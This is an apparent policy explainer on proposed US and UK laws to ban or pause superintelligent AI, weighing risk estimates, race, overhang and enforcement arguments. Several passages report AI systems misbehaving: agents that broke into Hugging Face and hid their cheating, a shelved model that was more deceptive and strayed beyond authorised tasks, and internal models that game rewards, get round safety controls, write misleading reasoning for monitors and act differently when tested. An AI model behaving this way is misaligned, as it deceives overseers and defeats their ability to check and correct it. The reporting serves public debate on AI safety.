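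Some of these characteristics may describe models already on sale. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July tried to hide their cheating. Every chatbot has a "capacity" to deceive if that means only that it can write something false that a person believes, but the ban would cover far fewer systems if it means deceiving people reliably and without instructions. An agent that rewrites its own instructions or adds a tool to its software might also count as modifying its own functions. Depending on how the act defines these characteristics, it could prohibit only dangerous future systems or much of what is now on the market.

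The new department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities and the destruction of any superintelligence. Developers may be able to remove some knowledge about weapons from a model, but it is hard to see how they could remove the ability to deceive from one that can still write fiction or play poker. People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years. Companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", a phrase that usually means forcing a company to dissolve.

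### How the British offences work

Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill in the House of Commons on September 8, 2026. ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, wrote it with help from the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg, according to ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*. The details below come from a May draft, ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*. Its definition of superintelligence matches the one that Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* quotes from the introduced bill, except that the draft says "capabilities" instead of "capability".

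The draft defines superintelligence as an AI system that can seriously damage national security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. A person commits an offence by intentionally doing work designed to develop such a system or to make its development easier. Acting with "reckless disregard" for the risk of doing either is also an offence.

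A prosecutor could rarely prove that a laboratory was close to building something that could defeat the army. The draft therefore also relies on four "precursor skills", meaning abilities that suggest a system is getting closer to superintelligence:

- breaking into computer systems
- manipulating people into doing serious harm
- acquiring money and other financial resources
- developing high-risk technology such as weapons

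A model has one of these skills only if it can exercise it with little or no real human direction.

Suppose a London laboratory trains a new coding model that can break into 45 percent of test networks unaided, up from 20 percent. The legal test is whether an expert would consider this a "meaningful increase", and most experts probably would. If the laboratory set out to improve the model's hacking, it has committed the offence of intent, because the draft treats such work as facilitating superintelligence. It could not defend itself by showing that the work had benefits or followed a voluntary safety code.

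If the improvement was a side effect of better coding, the prosecution would have to prove recklessness. The court would presume a substantial risk of developing superintelligence, but the prosecution would still have to show that the laboratory failed to consider the risk, or went ahead when a reasonable developer would not have. The government would also have to prescribe precautions, such as filtering training data. A laboratory that skipped a relevant precaution would count as reckless unless there was evidence to the contrary.

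This test depends on how much a model improves, so it could permit a more dangerous model and prohibit a less dangerous one. A model that already breaks into 60 percent of test networks could stay on sale unchanged, while a developer that raised its model's rate from 10 to 40 percent might be committing a crime. The draft also leaves unclear what to compare a model with when a developer trains it from scratch. A new developer has no previous model to use for comparison, and using the best model on the market would allow every other developer to catch up to it.

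A model that gets better at general coding usually gets better at hacking too, and the draft requires precautions against gains that carry over like this. A strict reading would therefore stop much frontier development in Britain long before anyone came close to superintelligence. A lenient reading, with modest precautions and a high bar for "meaningful", might stop very little. The Home Secretary, who would write the regulations, would strongly influence which reading prevailed.

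The offences would apply only to activities in the UK, but an activity would count if a substantial part of its technical or organisational work took place there. A company that planned its training in London and ran it on computers in Iowa could be covered. A company that did all its work in California would not be covered, even if British customers used its models. The law would also bind the government, so the Ministry of Defence could not build a superintelligence.

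Individuals would face up to life in prison, and companies a fine of up to £18 million or 10 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of £20 billion, the maximum fine would be £2 billion, and a court could add about £2.7 million for each day the offence continued. The court would also have to confiscate the model's weights and normally order their destruction. A junior engineer charged with taking part would have a defence only if she did not intend to do prohibited work, could not reasonably have known about it and took all reasonable steps to avoid it. Because such penalties would encourage people to hide accidents, the government would have to set up a scheme to protect people who report them.

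The draft also provides for a pause in the strict sense. If a precursor skill approached a level that posed a material risk to national security, the Home Secretary could order the developer to stop the work for up to six months, even if nobody had broken the law. The order could be renewed, but only after a review and a statement of reasons to Parliament.

Stan (2026) reports in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* that more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support the bill, and that the government replied that it was not the right approach. Ministers are exploring narrower measures on national security, according to *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026). Bills from individual MPs rarely become law without government support.

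### AI that builds AI

Laboratories already use their models to write code and run experiments. A model that did most of this work itself could help build a better successor, which could then do the same. Several proposals would stop this process even if they allowed other AI development to continue.

The British draft makes automated AI research a separate offence, with the same maximum penalties as developing superintelligence. The offence covers work that aims to let AI systems carry out a substantial part of AI research with "material autonomy". A system has this autonomy if it influences the goals, designs or methods of the research and no person has specified or approved them before each important stage.

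Under this clause, an AI agent can lawfully propose five experiments and run the two that an engineer approves. But if the agent reads the results, chooses the next experiments and starts them on its own, the people who set it up may have committed a crime. For the precursor skills, the draft disregards human involvement that is "nominal or perfunctory". It has no such wording for automated research, so a laboratory might comply by having an engineer approve 200 proposals in an hour without reading them.

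In the United States, Representative Ro Khanna plans a Human Control Over AI Act. According to Stan (2026), *'Civilizational extinction risk'*, it would ban models that recursively improve themselves or change their own core objectives, containment or shutdown controls. The ban would last until federal safeguards existed and a new agency approved the activity. The agency would also license the training and deployment of frontier models. Employees who disabled safeguards or knowingly deployed an unauthorised system would face criminal penalties.

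Another proposal from 2026 is a five-year moratorium on AI that builds AI. Like the six-month pause in the open letter, it would have a clear end date, but that date could arrive before anyone had made automated research safe. Legislators would then have to renew the moratorium or let it lapse.

The Forbes contributor Lance Eliot, whose column appears in PulseAugur's *Lawmakers eye regulation for AI-building-AI systems*, says Anthropic has helped put the subject on the agenda. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in 2026 that he would be "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow AI development if other countries did the same, a remark that the U.S. Senate data centre bill cites. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he would support a pause if he knew that other countries and companies were pausing too. Both were talking about AI development in general, and neither offered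 to pause before others did.

### Which models count as superintelligence

The October 2025 statement uses the most demanding definition of superintelligence, an AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. No model on sale in December 2026 meets this definition. The definition in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act is less demanding, and it seems to have changed in September.

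The summary that Sen. Bernie Sanders's office released with the September 3 announcement applies the term to AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Read literally, this definition would arguably have banned models already on sale, since a model would only have to match human performance to qualify.

When the sponsors unveiled the bill on September 23, Roll Call described its target as AI that "exceeds" human cognition across domains. The Associated Press used the same verb in a report Fortune published as *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026). Two reporters could have shortened the phrase independently, but a deliberate change is more likely because the earlier wording was easy to attack.

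The law could define the prohibited AI as a model that "matches or exceeds" human performance or as one that "exceeds" it, and the difference matters when a model is about as good as a person at many tasks. Suppose a model does better than a typical professional at 35 of 100 tasks, equally well at 30 and worse at 35. It matches or exceeds the professional at 65 tasks but exceeds her at only 35. The person chosen for the comparison matters at least as much. The leading models already beat most adults at translation, programming and mathematics, so even "exceeds" might cover them if the law compares them with an average adult. They would probably fall outside the definition if it compares them with the best specialist in each field.

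The act's other test would cover a system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Nothing developers have disclosed suggests that a current model could do that. The British definition is similar but less demanding than it first appears. Its verbs are joined by "or" and the authorities include the police, so a system could qualify by helping criminals to "circumvent" the police, provided the damage to national security was serious. A very good hacking model might one day meet this test even if it were poor at most other things. The models that broke into companies' systems in the summer of 2026 caused nowhere near that much damage.

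Sobel had earlier proposed an amendment that would give ministers a "kill switch" for AI. According to ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, it defines superintelligence as AI that can "autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability". Because an AI must meet all three conditions, this definition is much harder to satisfy than the one in his bill.

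| Definition of superintelligence | Would it cover models on sale in December 2026? |
|---|---|
| Significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks (2025 statement) | No |
| Matches or exceeds humans across a broad range of tasks (US summary, September 3) | Arguably yes |
| Exceeds human cognition across domains (US bill, as reported on September 23) | Probably not, if the comparison is with experts |
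| Can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity (US bill, alternative test) | No sign of it |
| Can seriously damage UK security by overpowering or evading the authorities (UK bill) | Probably not |
| Can compromise national security, escape oversight and upend international stability (UK amendment) | No sign of it |

Definitions based on performance let a developer test a model against people before selling it. Nobody can safely test whether a system could overthrow a government, so a law that defines superintelligence by power needs something like the British precursor skills to be usable in court. President Trump has further confused the vocabulary by calling all AI "superintelligence" because, he says, the word "artificial" makes it sound fake. This would not affect a statute with its own definition, but it makes public support for a "superintelligence ban" harder to interpret.

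### When a company stops itself

Several AI companies have promised, usually in their published safety frameworks, to stop or delay work on their models under certain conditions. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders quotes three of these promises. In 2025, Meta said it would "stop development" and OpenAI said it would "halt further development" if a system became too dangerous to operate safely and they lacked adequate safeguards. In 2023, Anthropic said it would "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if their abilities outpaced its precautions.

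These pauses are conditional, and the company decides whether the condition holds and can change it. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its policy to remove a commitment to pause regardless of what its competitors did. On September 3, Sanders and Casar accused all three companies of taking no meaningful steps to back up their words.

Reuters reported on September 28 that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorised to do.

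OpenAI gave up a planned product because of its own test results, though no law required it to, so by the end of the month the accusation was at least too sweeping. But the company stopped the release of only one model, which is much less than halting further development, and it released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November. Outsiders had no say in whether either model passed.

A law that made OpenAI's decision a general rule would have to specify which work stops after a failed test. If the law stopped only the release, the developer could keep using the model internally, where the break-in at Hugging Face began. If it stopped all training, the developer could not retrain the model to fix the fault.

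## Arguments for and against a pause

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did badly in its tests. A general pause needs a broader justification, since it would also stop developers whose models had passed every test. Many opponents of a pause agree that advanced AI is dangerous. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants the whole industry to slow down, but in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) he calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

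The case for a pause has five premises:

1. Continued development carries a serious risk of catastrophe.
2. Methods for making AI safe are falling behind what AI can do.
3. Rules on use and duties on developers cannot prevent the worst outcomes.
4. People would use the time gained to reduce the risk.
5. The reduction in risk is worth more than the delay costs.

Amodei accepts the first two and much of the fourth. Most of the public argument is about the fifth. Opponents object that progress would jump when the pause ended, that a rival would take the lead, that people would die for lack of better AI, and that enforcement would give someone too much power.

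### How large the risk is

Paul Christiano helped invent the method of training chatbots on human feedback, and recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. In November 2026 he opened a series of lectures in Toronto by saying there was a high risk that AI systems with goals of their own would take over within three years. Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless* that he said anyone who tried to stop them, including Donald Trump, would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. Field (2026) reports in *'Sock puppets'* that Geoffrey Hinton, after whom the lectures are named, gave a similar warning at the event.

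A week later, speaking on a podcast as a private citizen, Christiano estimated the risk of an AI takeover within the next year. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he thought the risk was closer to 10 percent than to 1 percent, and significantly higher if developers raced ahead without precautions. He also saw perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year unless the industry slowed. If a takeover requires superintelligence, these figures imply that he saw at least a 30 percent chance of humans losing control once it exists.

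Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) expect human extinction if anyone builds superintelligence with methods like today's. *The Problem* sets out the position of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and quotes Hinton as giving a 10 percent chance of extinction within 20 years and, in April 2024, a chance of more than 50 percent.

Surveys give lower numbers. In a 2023 survey by the research group AI Impacts, 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences gave a median estimate of a 5 percent chance of human extinction or something similarly bad. In a forecasting tournament the year before, the median AI expert gave AI a 3 percent chance of causing extinction by 2100. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record of forecasting ordinary political and economic questions, put it at about 0.4 percent. Both the survey and the tournament are old by the standards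 of this field, and the forecasters underestimated AI's later progress in mathematics.

These risk estimates are opinions that differ by a factor of more than 100, and nobody has a track record of predicting AI takeovers. Amodei also says that the risk depends on how carefully companies build the technology. That is true, but it doesn't show that they will build it carefully. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, with little argument, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

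The first premise doesn't depend on a precise estimate. A 1 percent risk to everyone alive is serious by any ordinary standard, including the one-in-a-billion standard for airliners. Rejecting the premise requires confidence that the risk is far below 1 percent, and it is hard to see what evidence could support that confidence.

### Whether safety is falling behind

The best recent evidence for the second premise comes from inside Anthropic and OpenAI. For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates. They said that both companies have models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these models have been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Some thought researchers could fix this, while others wanted the companies to stop training new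 models.

They described two problems. The first is that as models trained with reinforcement learning become more capable, they get better at earning rewards without doing what the test was for, including by getting round safety controls. The second is that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading version for the monitors. To catch bad intentions, developers have relied on reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers.

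The sources are anonymous, and the report doesn't say how often any of this happens. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, the safety document it published with the model in November 2026, supports part of the account. The model showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. If a model behaves well partly because it recognises tests, a higher score may only mean that it has become better at recognising them.

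A defender of the companies can respond that OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's spokesperson told Mills that new safety requirements could slow releases further, and Anthropic's said the company had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security. These precautions are real and show that the tests catch some failures, but nobody knows how many they miss. One researcher told Mills that models smarter than people would be able to trick them, and that many existing safety methods would then stop working.

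Christiano also thinks no single current research approach has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence, according to *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), the interview in which he gave his figures. The hope is that AI systems will find a solution while rapidly improving themselves, which means trusting them when they are hardest to check.

### What other rules leave open

Supporters of a pause argue that other rules would come too late. A court can't award damages after human extinction, and a rule on use does nothing about a model that causes harm before it has any users. California and New York mainly require developers to publish plans and report incidents. An Anthropic spokesperson made a related point, telling Mills that keeping a model inside the company doesn't make it safe and that a developer's responsibility starts in training.

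But this argument supports regulating training and internal deployment, and a pause is only one way to do that. A government could require developers to get approval before giving a model access to their own systems. Amodei proposes a law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators with the same access as employees, a limit on how fast AI can improve itself, and a broader limit on the pace of frontier development. Nobody has tried most of these, and California's SB 53 has been in force for less than a year.

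Supporters of a pause reply that there may be no time to try milder rules. If Christiano is right about the next year, a law that Congress passes in 2027 and an agency implements in 2029 will come too late. But if superintelligence is 15 years away, governments can start with milder rules and tighten them as they learn. The third premise is the weakest of the first three because it depends on a forecast of when superintelligence will arrive, as well as on the limits of existing law.

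### What the extra time would buy

Researchers have argued about slowing AI since before ChatGPT was well known. In August 2022, *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) argued that delay gives researchers more time to make AI safe but leaves humanity exposed for longer to other dangers that a superintelligence might prevent, such as engineered pathogens. Delay therefore reduces the total risk only if the risk from AI is large compared with the others. That December, Katja Grace, who runs AI Impacts, published *Let's think about slowing down AI*. At the time, many people who worried about AI treated a slowdown as hopeless or extreme, and she pointed out that societies had held back other technologies, such as human cloning.

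In the Effective Altruism Forum's September 2023 debate on a pause, AI researcher Nora Belrose argued that a pause would backfire, partly because safety researchers learn most from the most capable models. Amodei held much the same view. He writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that the models of 2023 could not seriously deceive people or carry out cyberattacks, so studying them to learn about dangerous AI was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

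He has since changed his mind about the value of time. Current models deceive, cheat and break into computers, so researchers can study those failures directly. He thinks even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. He also thinks the matter is urgent, because AI has sped up AI research since about the summer. He fears within 6 to 12 months a group of agents like those that attacked Hugging Face could take over much of the internet.

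Christiano proposes a more specific pause, in which developers would stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect them from theft. He thinks this would take at least months, possibly 6 to 12. Constantin reports Christiano's claim that "extremely unsophisticated actors" recently got into the systems of both OpenAI and Anthropic, with enough access to extract most of the work on algorithms. The pause would have a clear end, since outsiders could test the security before work resumed. Christiano admits that few people share his view.

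The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* did much to start this debate, thinks most of the benefit of a pause would come late in AI development. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) expects safety research to speed up once a system with general human-level ability exists, because researchers can then test that system and use it to help them. He imagines a few weeks or months of very fast progress, then about a year of fast progress, then diminishing returns. If people pause too early, they may also decide that the pause was pointless and refuse to pause again when it would matter more.

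Christiano answers that a late pause may be impossible. If a company with poor security stops just short of superintelligence, another country can steal its methods and carry on. Both arguments may be right, in which case the best plan would be a short pause now to improve security and a longer one later to test the finished system. Few proposals take this approach, and most would start a single pause immediately and continue it until some condition is met.

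### Chips and ideas that pile up

The overhang objection is that progress would accumulate during a pause. Companies would keep buying chips and researchers would keep having ideas, and developers would use them all at once when the pause ended. Bostrom warns that this jump could be more dangerous than steady progress, because the world would have had no chance to adapt to the models in between. Belrose made the same argument in 2023.

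*New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, an October 2026 estimate by the research group Epoch AI, puts growth in the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter at 2.5-fold a year. If sales keep growing at that rate, the total stock of installed chips will grow about as fast, multiplying by about 6.25 (2.5 × 2.5) over two years. If algorithms also keep becoming six times as efficient each year, as they have recently, their efficiency will multiply by 36 over the same period. Developers would then have roughly 225 times as much effective compute (computing power multiplied by algorithmic efficiency).

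The table shows what would be available after a two-year ban on training larger models, depending on what else stopped. The last column covers a capability that would otherwise have been more than two years away.

| During the two years | Effective compute when the ban ends (start = 1) | Delay that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Chip sales keep growing and research continues | 225 | Almost none |
| Chip sales keep growing, research on algorithms stops | 6.25 | About 16 months |
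| Chip sales stay flat, research on algorithms stops | 2.8 | About 19 months |
| Both stop | 1 | 24 months |

The calculation assumes that no chips wear out, that developers can switch all of them to training at once, and that the old rates of growth return as soon as the ban ends. The first row therefore understates what a pause would achieve. A developer can't immediately run a training job 225 times the size of its last one, because a job that large requires data, engineering and many smaller experiments. Companies would probably also buy fewer chips if they couldn't use them to train better models, although demand from customers of existing models would keep sales up.

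Even in the first row, AI doesn't arrive sooner than it would have without a pause. It reaches the same level after two years, but suddenly. The objection is strong against a pause that stops only large training runs and ends on a fixed date, like the six months proposed in 2023. It is much weaker against a pause that also covers chips or research on algorithms, or one that ends in steps, for example by letting the largest permitted training run double every few months. Those versions cost more and are harder to enforce.

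### Losing to a country that carries on

The most important objection in Washington is probably that China would not stop. *The Free World Must Prevail*, an influential earlier essay from *Situational Awareness*, argues that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage, perhaps comparable only to that of nuclear weapons, and that authoritarian governments could use it for conquest and for total control at home. Amodei gives the same reason, among others, for opposing a halt.

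How much a pause would risk depends on how far behind China is. Anthropic, which favours keeping the lead, says democracies have a substantial advantage in compute. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that Huawei's site at Horinger, one of China's largest AI data centres, has about 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, in Tennessee. This compares two sites rather than two countries, but the gap is very wide. The best Chinese models are only some months behind those that American companies have released, though further behind those companies' unreleased models.

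If the United States leads China by eight months and China continues at its present speed, a six-month American pause would cut the lead to two months, and a one-year pause would put China four months ahead. The real loss might be smaller, because Chinese developers learn from American models and would have fewer new ones to copy. *America First*, an essay on whether the United States could slow down by itself, starts from the claim that only one country can currently produce a frontier model. It notes that the supposed need for a global agreement rests on the idea that China would otherwise overtake the United States. If China is too far behind to do that, the United States could pause briefly on its own and stay ahead, but it would probably lose its lead if it paused for several years.

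Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* defends disclosure laws like SB 53. Its defence is convincing because disclosure takes little time or money, but the same argument doesn't apply to a pause.

A better reply is that winning may not be worth it. Grace argued in 2022 that a race towards something likely to kill everyone, including the winner, is not an ordinary arms race. An invented example shows what the disagreement depends on. A government competing with one other country values building superintelligence first at 100 and a catastrophe at 0. The chance of catastrophe is 30 percent if both countries race, 20 percent if the government pauses alone, and 15 percent if both pause. If there is no catastrophe, the government has an 80 percent chance of being first when both countries race or both pause, and a 50 percent chance when it pauses alone.

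| | A rival's safe victory is worth 20 | A rival's safe victory is worth 70 |
|---|---|---|
| Both race | 59 | 66 |
| Pause alone | 48 | 68 |
| Both pause | 71 | 80 |

Pausing together is the best outcome for the government whether it regards a Chinese victory as a disaster or as a disappointment. Pausing alone is worse than racing if it regards a Chinese victory as a disaster, and slightly better if it regards one as a disappointment. The race objection therefore works against a unilateral pause but much less well against an agreed one, provided that each side can check that the other has stopped.

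Attitudes to China can also change the odds. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, an essay critical of Amodei, argues that other nations may see an American push for dominance as aggression and respond with an arms race. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how technology executives have promoted the idea of a race. The day after Trump's 2025 inauguration, the head of Scale AI took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling him that America must win the "AI war". The executives' stake in the argument is a reason to check it carefully, though China does have AI companies.

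Christiano argues that a company racing ahead with weak security is also developing methods that China can steal, so he thinks the present course is bad for American national security and a pause to improve security would protect the lead. If he is right about how easy theft has become, this is the best answer to the race objection for a pause of up to a year. Amodei wants the United States to seek cooperation with China on safety while keeping its controls on chip exports. The two governments have taken steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents, but this is far short of an agreement to pause development.

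### Deaths that better AI could prevent

About 170,000 people die every day, many of them from diseases that more advanced AI might help cure. Amodei, whose father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, believes that AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. Delay would also slow economic growth, which matters most to the poor. Bostrom's paper is the most careful attempt to weigh these losses against the risk of extinction. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition.

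His simplest model asks whether to launch a superintelligence now or never. He assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average, and that a successful launch would raise this to about 1,400 years, the life expectancy of someone who kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. If *x* is the probability that the launch kills everyone, launching increases life expectancy when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

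which holds for any *x* below about 97 percent. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the limit would be 33 percent.

The choice is more often between launching now and launching later. In Bostrom's second model, the risk starts at *p* and safety research reduces it by a fixed fraction *g* each year. Meanwhile people die at a rate of 1 in 40 a year. The best time to wait is

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)],

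where *r* = −ln(1 − *g*), *m*₀ is the death rate before launch (1/40) and *m*₁ the rate afterwards (1/1,400). When the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the model recommends launching immediately. With a starting risk of 20 percent that falls by a tenth each year, *r* is 0.105, the bracket comes to 1.07 and the best wait is about eight months.

The waiting times below are from Bostrom's tables, and the last column follows from his formula.

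| Yearly fall in risk | Wait if risk starts at 20% | Wait if it starts at 50% | Wait if it starts at 80% | Risk left after the wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | 14.3 years | 69% |
| 10% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 19% |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 3% |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 1% |

Slow safety research shortens the wait in some cases, because waiting reduces the risk so little. The risk in the last column doesn't depend on the starting risk, because launch in the model comes when another year of research would save fewer expected years of life than would be lost to deaths during that year. If research reduces the risk by a tenth a year, launch comes when the chance of killing everyone is 19 percent.

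In Bostrom's model, the best wait gets longer if people care less about years in the distant future. With a discount of 3 percent a year and no safety progress, it is best never to launch when the risk is 50 percent or more. The wait gets shorter if life after the launch would be much better as well as longer. People who are old, sick or poor have more to gain and less to lose, so giving their interests extra weight also favours speed. If safety research accelerates late, the best plan is usually to reach human-level AI quickly and then pause for months or a few years. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark concludes from the paper, in his newsletter Import AI (2026), that a slowdown might make sense at the very end, but is risky.

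The paper is therefore less opposed to a pause than its 97 percent figure suggests. Bostrom also says that it doesn't support any particular policy, and it counts only the interests of people alive today. Häggström (2026), in *Full speed ahead!*, finds this restriction indefensible, especially from a philosopher known for stressing the value of future generations. If future people count, extinction is a vastly greater loss, and a delay of a few years does little harm by comparison. Bostrom found in earlier work that, on that view, even very long delays can be worthwhile if they reduce the risk of extinction. The acceptable risk may still be above zero, because waiting has dangers too. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity.

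A comment in the online discussion of Bostrom's paper defends his approach on the grounds that voters and governments give little weight to people who might live thousands of years from now. This is a fair description of politics, but most people do care whether the world ends, and not only because they would die with it. Another comment lists wanting one's children to be happy and to live in a world one understands, and a count of life-years leaves out much of this.

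The count also does not reflect how the years are distributed. Bostrom notes that the probability of catastrophe could be read as the fraction of people killed. On that reading, the simplest model would justify a launch that was certain to kill 96 percent of humanity, as long as the other 4 percent then lived for 1,400 years each, though hardly anyone would accept such a launch.

Häggström's other main complaint is that Bostrom never mentions consent. A patient decides for herself whether to have an operation, whereas a few companies would make the decision about AI for 8 billion people. Häggström thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree first, but he doesn't ask for unanimity because that would amount to a ban.

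The model's constant death rate of 1 in 40 a year gives the right average lifespan, but it puts too many deaths in the next few years and too few in later decades. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 0.76 percent of the world's population dies each year, less than a third of the model's 2.5 percent. With the lower rate, and research that reduces the risk by a tenth a year, the same reasoning supports waiting until the risk is about 6 percent, not 19. That threshold would rise as today's population aged, but far fewer people would die during a short delay than the model implies.

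The benefits lost in a pause would depend on what it stopped. A pause on training more powerful models would leave today's models in use in hospitals and laboratories, and companies could still build better products on them. A moratorium on all new data centres would sacrifice more, since it would also limit how many people can use existing AI.

### Who would control a pause

Somebody has to decide when a pause begins, who is exempt and when it ends. In the 2023 debate, Matthew Barnett warned that an indefinite pause might need something close to a world government. Bostrom lists the danger that a strong control apparatus could push the future toward totalitarianism. He also worries that national security exemptions would move AI work from companies into the military, where there would be less public oversight and a greater risk that someone uses it to seize power.

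He distinguishes three kinds of pause, which concentrate power to different degrees.

| Who stops | What ends the pause | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| The leading company, by choice | A competitor catches up | Too short to help, since leads are a few months |
| All companies in one country, by law | A change in the law | Work moves abroad or into the military |
| All countries, by agreement | A new agreement | A permanent halt, or an enforcement body with too much power |

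Incumbent companies could gain as well. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that a race for profit is likely to lead to bad outcomes but doesn't want Amodei to set the pace. Anthropic was ahead of OpenAI and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei published his first essay, so a slowdown might have preserved its lead. Whether a pause helps the leader depends on its design. A ban on all new training would keep the best model on the market in first place, while a cap at the current leader's level would let competitors catch up.

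The main reply is that continuing development concentrates power too. Mills reports that some people see a solution in keeping the most advanced models inside the top companies, which would sell products based on them but not the models themselves. If those models are as powerful as their makers expect, a handful of executives would control something that no government or competitor has. An agency that can inspect data centres and halt training is powerful, but its power is narrower than those executives' would be.

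This reply is strongest for a pause with built-in limits, such as a fixed term, court review and no exemption for the government's own projects. It is weaker for a permanent global ban, because inspectors would have to watch more and more ordinary computers as training became cheaper. A government can also stretch any power it has, as the Trump administration did when it used export controls against Anthropic in June 2026.

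### Opinion among researchers and the public

Experts disagree about how fast AI should progress as well as how risky it is. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, about 35 percent of researchers said a slower rate of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, while 38 percent chose a faster rate and 27 percent the current one. Progress has become much faster since then, so someone who favoured the 2023 rate might well want a slowdown now.

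In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), including Jakub Pachocki and Jared Kaplan, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Anthropic. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They wanted the option to slow down but did not call for anyone to use it yet. People who sign a public letter are not a representative sample of their colleagues. By November, Pachocki had gone further and proposed industry-wide limits on AI development (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*).

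The American public is more worried than enthusiastic about AI. In an AP-NORC poll published in October 2026, 64 percent of adults said that AI was developing too fast and 8 percent said too slowly. A Quinnipiac poll the month before found that 73 percent were "somewhat" or "very" concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

Neither result shows support for a pause. People may think AI is developing too fast because of job losses or cheating in schools, and want rules on those uses rather than a pause. "Somewhat concerned" covers both people who would accept large sacrifices to reduce the risk and people who would accept none. A 2025 poll by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition, asked about a pause more directly. It found 64 percent of American adults thought superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never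 be developed. That wording combines a conditional pause with a permanent ban, and it leaves out the drawbacks of either and what China might do.

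## Whether a pause could be enforced

An agreed pause answers much of the race objection, but only if each side can check that the other has stopped. Depending on what the pause covers, inspectors would have to detect large training runs, new data centres, sales of AI chips, or AI research done by AI systems. New data centres and chip shipments leave physical traces. Training runs and automated research are harder to detect, because a training run happens inside a building that may have other uses, and automated research looks from outside like a company using its own software.

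The most detailed plan comes from researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) drafts a treaty article by article and discusses how to verify each part. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a milder design, an inspectorate modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Both plans depend on frontier training needing thousands of expensive chips.

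### Chip makers and data centres

New AI chips are easiest to count at the factory. Nvidia, TSMC and ASML dominate their stages of production, and two or three other companies make most of the fast memory that AI chips need. By comparison, Belfield notes, each of the dual-use goods that nuclear suppliers control has 6 to 59 manufacturers. He thinks a registry of advanced chips could start with reports from only six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta.

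Factory records would not cover chips already sold, and they don't show what buyers do with them. China is also building its own supply chain, which Western companies' records would not cover. That supply chain is still much smaller, as Epoch AI's 7 percent estimate for Huawei's Horinger site suggests.

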